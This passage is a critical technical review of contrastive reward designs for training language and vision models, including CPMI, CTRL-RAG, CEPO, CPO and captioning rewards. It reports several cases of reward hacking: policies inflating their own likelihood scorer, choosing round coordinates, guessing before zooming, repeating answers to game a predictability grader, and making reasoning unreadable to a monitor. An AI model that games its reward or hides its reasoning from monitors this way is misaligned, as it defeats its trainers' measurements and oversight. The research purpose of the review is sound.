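The printed CPMI formula conditions only on the question and the step being scored. Elsewhere, Lee and colleagues describe it as comparing the model's belief before and after the step, which would require the earlier steps in the context, so anyone who reimplements CPMI has to choose whether to include them. With the earlier steps included, the step scores add up to the change over the whole solution. Without them, a late step that restates earlier results gets credit for everything the earlier steps established.

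Lee and colleagues computed the scores with Qwen3-8B-Base. They divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the answer, so that a long answer doesn't outweigh a short one. As a result, the score is no longer an exact change in log-odds when the answers differ in length. They also averaged over four prompt templates that word the same instruction differently, because a model's probabilities shift with the phrasing.

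For each problem, they sample four wrong answers from the same model. On easy problems, where the model keeps answering correctly, they instead make edits such as changing an operator or flipping a sign. In the generation prompt in their appendix, they give the model the correct answer and ask for plausible wrong ones, preferably the result of a faulty step. If there is no faulty step, they ask for a number that is off by 1, 2 or 10%.

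The scores lie roughly between −3 and 3, and the next stage needs labels between 0 and 1:

label = sigmoid((score − median) / median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median, and outliers hardly affect it. A step with the median score gets a label of 0.5, whatever the score's sign. If the median were 0.4 and the deviation 0.5, a step with a score of 0.2 would get a label of 0.40, even though it moved the model towards the right answer. The labels therefore rank steps against the rest of the dataset, not by whether they are correct.

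Lee and colleagues labelled 80,000 solutions in this way, half to school arithmetic problems and half to MATH problems. They then trained a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, to predict the labels. They built the model on Qwen3-4B-Base.

### What each term contributes

The ablation trains the process reward model on one term of the formula at a time. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. ProcessBench tests whether the model finds the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench tests nine aspects of step quality. For the MATH500 column, a policy wrote eight solutions to each problem and the process reward model picked the one with the highest average step score.

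| Labels built from | AUC | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference term only | 0.419 | 15.5 | 41.9 | 41.6 |
| Distractor term only | 0.725 | 24.7 | 57.4 | 40.8 |
| Both | 0.765 | 39.5 | 60.0 | 50.4 |

Most of the ability to tell good steps from bad ones comes from the distractor term. Choosing between whole solutions needs both terms, and using either one alone is about nine points worse.

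An AUC of 0.419 means that the reference term did slightly worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues call this reward hacking because the score can rise without the model learning to reject wrong steps. The term doesn't fit well, since no policy was being trained to maximize the reward. As a control, they replaced the labels after the first step with random numbers, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.379. A model can evidently fall below 0.5 on this test without meaningful signal in its labels, so the reference-only result is best read as a failure to discriminate.

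The reference term may fail here, even though reference-only rewards train policies quite well, partly because the methods compare different things. A group-relative update compares completions of the same prompt, so effects specific to that prompt cancel out. The process reward model learns from steps pooled across 80,000 solutions, and a question whose reference starts out very improbable leaves more room for a large gain than one whose answer is nearly obvious. Any text that brings the model closer to stating a number also raises the probabilities of both the reference and the distractors. The second bracket reduces both effects. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a simple test would be to compare steps only within each problem.

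Using one, two or four distractors changed the results by only a few points, and a single distractor gave the best MATH500 accuracy. Lee and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which one distractor concentrates the score on the hardest wrong answer, while four reduce the variance but dilute the signal with easier ones. Dilution is plausible, because a plain average weights easy and hard wrong answers equally. The claim about the hardest wrong answer is weaker, because the procedure they describe samples wrong answers without selecting the hardest, so a single draw would be the hardest only by luck. Replacing the average with InfoNCE would show whether dilution is the cause. For now, one good distractor looks sufficient for labelling, and using four protects against an unlucky draw.

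### Cost, and two figures for the same accuracy

Automatic step labels usually come from rollouts. A model finishes the solution several times from each step (eight in this study), and the label is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. Process Advantage Verifiers (PAV), a variant that takes more compute, adds a bonus for the progress that a second model makes from the step. The table compares both methods with CPMI and two mixtures, with time and tokens shown relative to plain rollouts.

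| Labels | AUC | ProcessBench | PRMBench | MATH500, best of 8 (%) | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0.759 | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 100% | 100% |
| PAV | 0.757 | 36.6 | 49.6 | 47.2 | 117% | 238% |
| CPMI | 0.765 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 16% | 2% |
| Rollouts for the first step, then CPMI | 0.766 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 49.4 | 30% | 18% |
| Rollouts for the first three steps, then CPMI | 0.804 | 36.6 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 56% | 49% |

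CPMI needs only 2% of the tokens because it generates almost no text apart from the distractors. The time falls less because the model still has to read and score five answers under each of four templates, which makes twenty scores for every step.

The saving is the best-supported result in the table. The advantage in quality depends on the test. CPMI leads rollouts by only 0.006 in AUC but by 20 points on PRMBench, and it scores below PAV on ProcessBench. When Lee and colleagues trained the grader with a loss that ranks steps against each other, CPMI also scored below rollouts on ProcessBench, 35.6 to 37.9. On both step benchmarks, they chose the threshold that gave the best score on each dataset, which helps every method and hides any problem with the absolute level of the labels.

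CPMI's accuracy on MATH500 is 48.2% in this comparison but 50.4% in the ablation, although both are supposed to use the full formula and the best of eight solutions. The paper doesn't explain why. The scores also differ on ProcessBench (34.6 and 39.5) and PRMBench (58.8 and 60.0), while the AUC is 0.765 in both. These differences are too large to be rounding, so the two rows probably come from different training runs or settings. They may have used different numbers of distractors, though the identical AUC would then be a coincidence. The main comparison uses four, the ablation table doesn't state how many it used, and a single distractor gave the best MATH500 accuracy.

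The gap of 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500, about one standard error for an accuracy near 50%. Other results vary even more. Using rollouts for three steps instead of two raises the accuracy from 47.0% to 56.6%, but the same change lowers it from 49.6% to 48.1% when the early labels come from PAV. Differences of two or three points between single runs should therefore be treated as weak evidence, including CPMI's 2.8-point lead over rollouts on MATH500. The ablation's conclusion is better supported, because even an accuracy of 48.2% is 6.6 points above the accuracy with the reference term alone.

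### CPMI is not a Jeffreys divergence

Lee and colleagues justify CPMI as an approximation to the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let Q be the model's distribution over answers before the step and P the distribution after it. Then

J(P, Q) = sum over answers of (P − Q) × log(P / Q)

No term in this sum can be negative, because both factors are positive when P is larger than Q for an answer and both are negative when P is smaller. CPMI is negative whenever a step favours the distractors, so the sum can't match it on those steps, which are the ones a grader most needs to catch.

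The derivation starts from the fact that the Jeffreys divergence equals the average of log(P / Q) over answers drawn from P, minus its average over answers drawn from Q. CPMI has the same form, but its first answer is always the reference rather than a draw from P. Lee and colleagues justify this substitution by assuming that P is close to a distribution with all its weight on the reference. This assumes that the model already gives the right answer after the step, which is what the score is supposed to measure.

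A case with only two possible answers shows how much this matters. If the probability of the right answer goes from p before the step to p′ after it, then

J = (p′ − p) × CPMI

Suppose p is 0.5. A good step that raises it to 0.9 has a CPMI of 2.20 and a Jeffreys divergence of 0.88. A bad step that lowers it to 0.1 has a CPMI of −2.20 but the same Jeffreys divergence, 0.88. The divergence shows that the step changed p, but not in which direction. The two quantities agree only when p′ − p is close to 1, that is, when a single step takes the model from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right.

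In practice, CPMI differs from the Jeffreys divergence in two more ways. The distractors are not plain draws from Q, because they are wrong by construction and the prompt that produces them contains the correct answer. Log-likelihoods divided by length also don't correspond to probabilities that add up to 1. These differences don't count against CPMI as a score. The change in log-odds is enough reason to use it, and it is an advantage that the score can be positive or negative. But the properties of the Jeffreys divergence are not a reliable basis for predicting how CPMI will behave.

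### No policy has been trained on it

The evidence for CPMI comes only from ranking steps and choosing among finished solutions, and Lee and colleagues list the lack of policy training among their limitations. Best-of-8 selection is a weak test of whether a score can be exploited, because the grader only chooses among eight solutions that the policy would have written anyway. Training on the score could teach the policy to write steps that make the distractors less likely without improving the solution. VeriFree, *RLPR* and the log-probability rewards have been used to train policies, but without a distractor.

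If a designer used CPMI to score whole completions under GRPO, the starting probabilities would drop out, leaving the unbounded raw margin, here between the length-normalised log-likelihoods of the right and wrong answers. Using this margin might still help with the vanishing reasoning that Kwiatkowski and colleagues found on proofs. If long reasoning lowers the likelihood of any proof that follows it, right or wrong, the subtraction would cancel that penalty, and the policy would gain less by omitting the reasoning.

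## Scoring the same completion with the right and the wrong context

CPMI scores reasoning by its effect on the answer that follows. Swapping the context measures instead how much a completion owes to what came before it, by scoring it with the right context and again with a wrong one or none:

margin = log p(completion | prompt, right context) − log p(completion | prompt, wrong context)

The context can be a retrieved page, the result of a tool call, a solution or the policy's own reasoning. For example, the sentence "The patients lived on polished rice" is far more probable after a page about beriberi than after one about scurvy. The second score takes little compute because the model only processes existing text.

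The margin measures how much a completion depends on the context, and a completion can depend on a page without answering the question. One that copies the page's heading and opening sentence gets a large margin even if it never mentions thiamine, so correctness usually has to be checked separately.

### Removing the most important document

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards the policy for relying on the documents that support the answer. Its training questions come from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets that mark which documents those are.

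The policy first writes a completion with all the documents in view. The scoring procedure then removes one supporting document at a time, leaves everything else in place, and recomputes the log-likelihood of the completion. The document whose removal lowers it most is the critical one:

contribution = log p(completion | all documents) − log p(completion | all documents except the critical one)

reward = contribution / √(number of tokens), or 0 if the contribution is 1 or less

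Suppose a completion of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −40 with all the documents, −43 without a page on rice milling and −52 without the page on beriberi. Its contribution is 12 and its reward is 1.2.

The threshold of 1 removes small differences that are probably noise. In a preliminary check, more than 95% of the completions that scored below 1 contained nothing from the supporting documents. It isn't clear whether those scores were taken before or after the division by length, which changes the score of a 100-token completion by a factor of ten.

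Without any division by length, the policy learned to write long, repetitive completions that ran into the length limit. Dividing by the number of tokens kept the length from changing, while dividing by the square root of that number let the length rise at first and then settle. The square root still leaves some incentive to write longer completions, because if every token contributes equally, a completion four times as long earns twice the reward.

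Citations can also earn it. In a token-by-token example from the paper, document numbers such as "2" and "3" score consistently high, as do dates copied from the documents. A policy could therefore raise its reward by citing the right document and then misreading it. Repeated citations earn much less, and the reason may be that the first citation makes the second easy to predict, with or without the document. This is more likely than the explanation Tan and colleagues give, the square root, because the square root divides every token's score by the same number.

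### Faithfully wrong answers and the correctness gate

Tan and colleagues describe a failure they call "faithfully wrong", in which the policy accurately reports false information from a document. The scoring procedure removes only documents marked as supporting, so an error copied from an irrelevant document receives little reward. But a wrong answer can still be rewarded if a supporting document contains an error or the policy takes the wrong fact from it. For example, if the page on beriberi also mentions riboflavin, a completion can wrongly answer "riboflavin" while depending heavily on that page.

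Their remedy is to rescale the contrastive rewards in each group so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then multiply each by correctness, which is 1 if the reference appears in the answer and 0 otherwise. The table compares this product with the sum of the two numbers for four illustrative completions.

| Completion | Contrast, rescaled | Correct | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
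| Right, taken from the document | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Right, from memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, taken from the document | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores gives a faithful but wrong completion the same reward as one that is right from memory. Multiplying them gives both completions no reward. The designer of a document assistant may want this, but it would be a poor choice where the documents are unreliable. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalise a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document.

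They trained two Qwen3 models, each with and without written reasoning. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 30B, reasoning | 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 81.6 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| Correctness | 83.6 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Correctness and citations | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Contrast alone | 83.8 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
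| Contrast × correctness | 85.0 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 83.1 |

The gated reward beats correctness alone by 1.4 to 3.4 points. About 2.4 points of the largest gain come from a single biomedical test, on which correctness with a citation bonus did equally well. On PRGB, a benchmark that replaces facts with placeholders so that the model can't rely on memory, the results show contrast alone leading correctness by 0 to 3.6 points. This contradicts the paper's text, which claims a lead of more than 3 points in every comparison.

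The gate is justified more by argument than by measurement. Tan and colleagues did not count answers that were faithful to the source but wrong, and the gate changed the average by between −0.1 and +1.2 points. Multiplying instead of adding gained 0.2 points for the 30B model without reasoning. When they averaged over the supporting documents instead of using the critical one, adding was better by 0.6 points. But the supporting documents in these datasets contain the evidence for the answer, so the runs hardly tested what happens when a source is mistaken. I would keep the gate wherever the answer can be checked.

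CTRL-RAG computes likelihoods with the policy it is training, so the policy can raise its reward by changing its own probabilities. During training, the completions became steadily less likely without the critical document, while their likelihood with all the documents soon levelled off. Accuracy without any documents stayed at about 28%, so the model was not simply forgetting. Tan and colleagues had to leave out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because every run that included it collapsed within 20 steps.

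A frozen scorer prevents this. MAVEN, the method in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), trains a policy to collect evidence from a long text, and a separate model with fixed weights scores the correct answer with and without that evidence. The evidence's value is the relative fall in the answer's average negative log-likelihood, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.5 gives 0.75. The policy can raise this value only by choosing different evidence. But MAVEN compares the evidence only with no evidence, so a passage that just narrows the answer to the B vitamins would also score well.

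### A nearby wrong crop

In the zoom reward of Helm and Gurevych, the context is part of an image. The policy reads a question, reasons, and calls a tool with the coordinates of a rectangle. It then sees an enlarged crop and writes a second text that contains the answer. Nobody has labelled the right region, so Helm and Gurevych treat the chosen crop as right whenever the answer is right. They then replace the policy's rectangle and crop with a wrong rectangle and its crop, and score the second text again.

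The wrong crops become harder during training. The measure of difficulty is overlap, the area the two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. The overlap stays at zero for the first 30% of training and then rises steadily to 0.175.

Each token of the second text gets a score:

token score = log( 2p / (p + p′) )

Here p is the token's probability with the policy's crop and p′ is its probability with the wrong one. Each token's score is two-item InfoNCE applied to that token alone, with a lower limit of −1.5 to keep a single very unlikely token from dominating the sum. The method adds up the token scores and applies tanh to keep the total between −1 and 1. If the answer is right, the policy gets 0.1 times the result on top of the reward for correctness.

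A model can raise the sum by padding its answer. A token with a probability of 0.90 with the true crop and 0.80 with the wrong one scores 0.06. Ten such tokens bring the squeezed sum to 0.52 and forty bring it to 0.98, so a long text that slightly favours the true crop earns almost the full bonus. The small weight of 0.1 doesn't always limit the effect of padding. In a group where every answer is right, GRPO's scaling cancels the weight, and the bonus alone determines the advantages.

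When the crops were easy throughout training, the model learned to answer before zooming. Asked about the colour of a blue backpack in a large photograph, it guessed black from the full image, zoomed in on a fifth of the picture and wrote that the crop showed a black backpack. A wrong answer earns no bonus, but guessing before zooming still earns one whenever the guess is right. Helm and Gurevych never saw the model change its guess after zooming.

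Training two other vision-language models, InternVL and Gemma, produced a different exploit. The substitute rectangles had irregular coordinates, and on InternVL the policy began to choose very round ones, such as 100, 100, 400, 400. The digits alone then distinguished the two contexts, whatever the crops showed. Helm and Gurevych fixed this by leaving the tool call unchanged and swapping only the crop. Other designs should likewise change only the part of the context that the completion is supposed to use.

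### Were easy crops worse than no contrast?

The main runs all train Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the same 6,698 questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over four benchmarks. The model has the tool in every row except the first.

| Reward in addition to correctness | Weight | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, no tool | – | 72.56 |
| Any tool use that ends in a right answer | 0.01 | 74.83 |
| Same | 0.03 | 71.84 |
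| Same | 0.30 | 73.93 |
| Same | 1.00 | 73.55 |
| Contrast, easy crops only | 0.1 | 71.96 |
| Contrast, overlap up to 0.15 | 0.1 | 73.34 |
| Contrast, overlap up to 0.175 | 0.1 | 75.40 |
| Contrast, overlap up to 0.20 | 0.1 | 65.53 |

Training with easy crops scored 71.96, against 74.83 for the simpler reward, which credits any tool use that ends in a right answer. The runs are too different to show whether an easy contrast is worse than none. Their weights differ by a factor of ten, and the simpler reward was not run at 0.1, the weight used with easy crops. The 74.83 is also the best result from four weights. The other three gave between 71.84 and 73.93, a range that includes the easy-crop score. Those scores followed no clear order, so either the weight matters unpredictably or single runs vary by a few points.

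The full method's lead of 0.57 points, the main result, is also within this variation. An overlap of 0.175 was also the best of the settings tried on these benchmarks, and the neighbouring settings did much worse. Helm and Gurevych describe 0.15 to 0.20 as a range of good values, yet 0.20 gave the worst result in the table. One possible explanation is mislabelling, because a wrong crop that overlaps the policy's own may still contain the object. The reward then penalises the policy for a description that fits both crops.

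Comparing easy crops with the full curriculum is fairer because only the overlap schedule changes. The two differ by 3.4 points, and the guess-then-verify behaviour may explain why. Easy crops probably did harm here, although they were not clearly worse than no contrast.

The simpler reward did better in other tests. On synthetic grids of muffins and chihuahuas, it scored 86.60% against 83.70% when the question named one cell, and 70.75% against 63.00% when the model had to find the odd one out. It also scored higher on InternVL (72.08% against 67.01%) and Gemma (69.87% against 67.74%). But the contrastive reward did better as a first stage of training. After further training on correctness alone, the model that started with it scored 77.06% against 75.91% on Qwen and 73.00% against 72.41% on InternVL.

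### Token weights from a right and a wrong answer: CEPO

GRPO gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so "polished rice" gets no more credit than "therefore". Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, use a contrast to distribute the credit. They show the policy the question together with the right answer, then the question with a wrong one, and compute for each token of the existing completion

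token score = log p(token | question, right answer, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, wrong answer, earlier tokens)

By Bayes' rule, this is the change in log-odds that the token causes. The wrong answer comes from a failed completion in the same group, so obtaining it requires no extra sampling.

In a right completion, the token's weight is the ratio of the two probabilities, and in a wrong completion it is the inverse. Heakl and colleagues limit the weight to between 0.5 and 1.5 and mix it with plain GRPO:

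token advantage = completion's advantage × (1 − λ + λ × weight)

Suppose "rice" has a probability of 0.30 when the prompt gives thiamine as the answer and 0.05 when it gives riboflavin. The ratio is 6, which exceeds the limit, so the weight is capped at 1.5. With λ at its starting value of 0.5, the multiplier is 1.25, and an advantage of 1.73 becomes 2.16. No token's advantage can change by more than a quarter. Because λ falls to zero over the first 25 of the 50 training steps, the second half of training is ordinary GRPO.

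The multiplier is always positive, so a wrong completion can't get a positive advantage by resembling the right one. But in the paper's example, the weights are high on the final answer, among other places, and an early guess at that answer would be just as improbable with the wrong answer in context. CEPO would then reinforce a correct guess more strongly than the reasoning that follows it.

Heakl and colleagues trained two small Qwen3-VL models on geometry problems and tested them on five multimodal benchmarks. CEPO scored 43.43% with the 2B model, against 41.17% for GRPO, and 60.56% with the 4B model, against 57.43% for GRPO. But the CEPO runs used a learning rate five times as high as the other runs. With only 50 training steps, the higher learning rate could account for part or all of the gain.

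The learning rate also confounds the comparison between CEPO and RLSD, which should isolate the value of the wrong answer. RLSD is an earlier method that compares the right-answer prompt with the plain question and is otherwise the same as CEPO. It scored 58.51% with the 4B model. For the 2B model, the paper reports an average of 40.05%, but the five scores beside it average 40.97%. CEPO scored higher than both figures, but RLSD ran at the lower learning rate.

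Comparisons among CEPO's variants are more informative, assuming they shared a learning rate. With the 2B model, showing only the wrong final answer gave 43.43%, compared with 42.74% for showing the whole failed completion. Using whole completions for both the right and the wrong context gave 41.99%, and using only their beginnings or ends gave less than GRPO. Whole completions differ in wording and layout as well as in their answers, so these results fit the lesson from the round coordinates. The schedule for λ matters about as much, since holding λ at 0.5 gave 41.40%.

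### With and without the reference: CPO

Contrastive Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, has no wrong answer. It compares each token's probability when the prompt includes the reference with its probability when the prompt contains only the question:

disagreement = log p(token | question, reference, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

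token advantage = completion's advantage + 0.025 × disagreement

If the reference lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the disagreement is −2.3 and the adjustment is −0.06. The adjustment can cancel at most half of the completion's advantage, so it can't reverse the advantage's sign.

That protection disappears when all the completions in a group are right or all are wrong. Their ordinary advantages are zero, so the token term alone drives the update and nothing limits it. In an all-wrong group, the update raises the probability of any token that the reference prompt favours, even though no completion reached the answer. Xu and colleagues count this as a benefit, because GRPO learns nothing from such groups. When they trained only on these groups, the average score rose from 62.3 to 64.5.

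The reference prompt partly favours a style. It instructs the model to write a first-person account in the tone of someone solving the problem live, with verification and error correction, whereas the plain prompt requests only step-by-step reasoning. Expressions of doubt and rechecking could therefore earn token credit whether or not they helped. In one ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with a fixed worked example from an unrelated problem, which carries no information about the right answer. Averaging their seven benchmark scores gives 64.4 for this ablation, compared with 62.5 for GRPO and 70.2 for full CPO. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on the relevant reference and the full prompt, but the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the answer from that of the accompanying instructions.

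To test whether disagreement tracks correctness, Xu and colleagues found the first token in a solution whose disagreement passed a threshold and let the model finish the problem sixteen times from there. Accuracy was 57% where there was no disagreement and about 48% where the reference made the token ten times less likely. It was no higher where the reference made the token more likely, so the signal seems to identify bad steps but not good ones. The drop to 48% could partly reflect problem difficulty, because that figure comes only from solutions that contain a strongly disfavoured token, and harder problems may produce more of these solutions.

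Over three runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CPO solved an average of 69.4% of problems at least once in sixteen attempts, against 62.4% for GRPO, with standard deviations below 1 percentage point. This measure favours varied answers, and the difference was modest when only the single most likely answer counted. CPO's extra scoring adds about 20% to training time.

### With the policy's own reasoning and with someone else's

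The context can also be the reasoning that the policy wrote before its output. Comparing the output's score with and without that reasoning can reward the policy for needing some reasoning to be present, whatever its content. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for depending on the reasoning did not make the policy depend more on its content, and most of the measured dependence came from the format. Differences between training runs were also larger than differences between rewards.

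Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem, because their substitute is the group's other reasoning samples, which have the same format:

score = log p(output | its own reasoning) − log( average of p(output | reasoning) over all sixteen samples )

They divide the score by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant, cap it and add it to the task reward. They add it whether or not the answer is correct, because it is meant to reward informative reasoning rather than right answers. In coding, mathematics and formal-proof tasks where the checker had a deliberate loophole, policies trained with this term exploited the loophole less often.

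Without a gate, an unusual wrong answer can score higher than a common right one. Suppose fifteen samples answer "thiamine" and one answers "riboflavin", and each answer has a probability of 0.95 given its own reasoning and 0.01 given reasoning for the other answer. The riboflavin completion scores 2.63, because only its own reasoning makes that answer likely, while each thiamine completion scores 0.06. Without a cap, the policy would be rewarded for disagreeing with its other samples. The cap removes most of this difference. If both answers have two tokens, the settings from the mathematics runs (multiply by 3, cap at 0.1) give a bonus of 0.100 for riboflavin and 0.096 for thiamine.

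Reasoning can also make the output predictable by stating it in advance. To test for this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the reasoning samples contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share rose to 55.1%. A judge labelled only 0.9% of these completions as deliberate gaming, and the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They also did not find that outputs became noticeably more varied, which would have been the sign of the riboflavin strategy. Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. The rise in repeated answers makes me less confident, because a model can learn an exploit without stating that it is doing so.

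In one experiment, a 3B model solving simple equations was also rewarded for making a monitor expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs, the monitor could no longer read the model's reasoning, but the reasoning still predicted the model's own output. That run had the highest mutual-information score, but the model failed the task.

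## Scoring descriptions by whether they single out their target

When the completion is a description, such as "It is a B vitamin", a reward can keep it fixed and swap the target, here thiamine for riboflavin:

margin = fit(description, its own target) − fit(description, another target)

Image captioning has used such rewards since at least 2018. The description is a caption, the target is the photograph the model captioned, and the distractors are other photographs.

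### Generic captions and the 2018 rewards

Captioning models of the time learned to imitate human captions or to score well on CIDEr, a metric that counts the phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same image and gives rare phrases more weight. Both kinds of training favour safe captions that suit many images. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a model described two different photographs as "A vase with flowers sitting on a table". About half of the captions from conventional models repeated a training caption word for word.

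Liu and colleagues added a retrieval reward, and so did Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*. Both groups used a frozen retrieval model that gives the similarity s between a caption and an image:

reward = CIDEr − λ × max(0, m + s(caption, closest other image) − s(caption, own image))

The closest other image is the one in the training batch that best fits the caption. The penalty falls to zero once the caption fits its own image better than that one by at least m, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.2. Widening the gap further has no benefit, whereas under the log-sigmoid it always helps slightly. Luo and colleagues also add a penalty when another image's caption fits the photograph too well.

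CIDEr stays in the reward because the contrast does not directly penalise bad grammar. A list of relevant words can match an image as closely as a sentence does. The table shows the results as Luo and colleagues raised λ, the weight of the contrast. The retrieval model and groups of five people each chose between the captioned photograph and a similar one.

| Weight λ | Retrieval model correct (%) | At least 4 of 5 people correct (%) | CIDEr | Distinct captions for 5,000 images |
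|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.1 | 51.3 | 113.3 | 2,640 |
| 1 | 75.7 | 53.2 | 114.1 | 3,235 |
| 5 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 110.3 | 4,089 |
| 10 | 83.7 | 65.1 | 105.5 | 4,471 |

A small weight on the contrastive reward improved every reported metric. A large weight lowered CIDEr somewhat but produced captions that better helped people identify the target image. The large weight also produced the repetitive caption "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset in the sun".

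The retrieval model was an imperfect substitute for a human reader. On the test set, it found the right image for 80% of the captions trained with a weight of 10 and for 74% of human captions. But when people did the task, at least four of five chose the right image for 82% of the human captions and only 65% of the trained ones. Luo and colleagues checked for overfitting with a second retrieval model, which gave nearly the same accuracies and also scored the trained captions above the human ones. But it had the same architecture as the first, so the check could not reveal a weakness that the two models shared.

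### Harder distractor images

Liu and colleagues also tried to choose better distractors. They added photographs without captions to each batch and ranked them by how well they matched the human caption of a labelled image. Adding photographs without this selection gave a CIDEr of 114.6, the same as adding none. Drawing from the 100 best matches gave 114.1, and drawing from ranks 100 to 1,000 gave 117.1.

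They argue that the best matches failed because many of them also fit the caption. "A long restaurant table with rattan rounded back chairs" describes more than one restaurant, so a matching image of another restaurant is mislabelled when it is used as a distractor. The gaps are only a few points, but the zoom curriculum gave a similar result, with moderate overlap doing better than either extreme.

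Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, dropped CIDEr from the reward. Their retrieval model was CLIP, trained to match images with text on 400 million pairs. The reward was the log-probability of picking the right image over 99 random others from the same batch, which is InfoNCE up to a constant. The captions stayed fluent, which Dessì and colleagues attribute to starting from a captioner that already wrote well. Their very low learning rate, 10⁻⁷, probably helped too.

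On Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with their accompanying text, this training lowered CIDEr from 87.2 to 55.3. The fall is misleading, because web text often says little about the picture. People found the target among ten similar images 47.6% of the time with the new captions, compared with 36.2% with the captioner's earlier ones and 42.8% with the original web text. One new caption wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but its mention of a pink nose was enough for the reader to find the image.

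It is less clear how much the distractors contributed. Rewarding only similarity to the right image gave 85.2% retrieval accuracy, against 86.2% for the contrastive reward. Elsewhere the appendix gives 97.8% for what appears to be the same contrastive setting, so a one-point gap means little. A small difference is unsurprising, since most random photographs are easy to tell apart from the right image.

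Dessì and colleagues therefore replaced 5 or 10 of the 99 random images with the images closest to the target by CLIP's similarity scores. They trained on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and tested on two other datasets as well.

| Training | COCO, retrieval (%) | COCO, CIDEr | Web images, retrieval (%) | Web images, CIDEr | Flickr, retrieval (%) | Flickr, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
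| No contrastive training | 74.2 | 108.6 | 73.0 | 23.7 | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| 99 random distractors | 84.8 | 105.4 | 83.6 | 28.0 | 79.4 | 44.8 |
| 5 of them hard | 84.9 | 100.3 | 82.3 | 25.1 | 79.8 | 45.2 |
| 10 of them hard | 85.2 | 98.7 | 82.0 | 24.7 | 79.1 | 44.3 |

Hard distractors never raised retrieval by more than 0.4 points, and on the web images they lowered it. CIDEr fell in every case except on Flickr with five hard distractors. Dessì and colleagues suggest that the harder task made the captioner overfit the quirks of the frozen retrieval model. Mislabelled distractors are another possible cause. For the test with people, Dessì and colleagues removed neighbours with a similarity above 0.8 because many were near-duplicates of the target, but they describe no such limit for training. With InfoNCE, even a few near-duplicates among 99 images could substantially harm training.

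The experiment also didn't test whether hard distractors help a captioner tell similar images apart, as they are meant to, because the candidates in its retrieval tests were random. Dessì and colleagues had a harder test, with sets of ten similar images or neighbouring video frames, on which training with random distractors raised accuracy from 28.7% to 34.0%. They don't report results on this test for the captioners trained with hard distractors. The table is good evidence that harder distractors don't improve captions in general, but it doesn't show whether they help with fine distinctions.

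### Bad captions as negatives

The wrong alternative can also be a bad caption of the right image. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) used such captions in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* because a captioner trained with plain CLIP similarity as its reward had learned to exploit it. The captioner's CIDEr score fell from 112.4 to 1.1, and repeated words per caption rose from 1.5 to 11.2.

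They collected captions with this kind of damage from two captioners, one trained on CLIP similarity and the other on PAC-S, a variant of it. They then fine-tuned CLIP to match each image with its human caption rather than the damaged ones. The contrast is limited to this fine-tuning step, and during reinforcement learning the new model scores a completion only by its similarity to the right image.

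Moratelli and colleagues also made negatives by hand to imitate the observed errors. They removed, repeated or swapped words in human captions, or replaced a word with a random one. The table shows the CIDEr scores of captioners trained with each version of the reward.

| Damaged captions used as negatives | Without hand-made negatives | With hand-made negatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.2 |
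| From the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 | 70.0 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 | 60.4 |

Adding the hand-made negative captions lowered the score by 9 points in one case and 21 in the other. Moratelli and colleagues do not explain why. One possibility is that a human caption with two words swapped still reads mostly like a human caption, so training the reward against it also lowers the reward for human phrasing. In the last row, a CLIP-based score that also uses the human captions was 0.808 with and without the hand-made negatives, which suggests that they hurt the wording more than the content.

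Even the best version scored well below the original CIDEr of 112.4, but its captions identified their images better. CLIP ranked the right image first for 47.1% of them, up from 24.8%. CLIP was also the starting point for the reward, so this test favours the method.

Some newer caption rewards still use retrieval. *Re3Cap* (2026) includes a baseline that rewards a caption when the images retrieved with it resemble the original. *CapRL* (2025) instead gives the caption to a language model that must answer questions about the image without seeing it. A caption that mentions a "red frisbee" lets that model answer a question about the frisbee's colour.

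### Explaining why a reward model preferred one response

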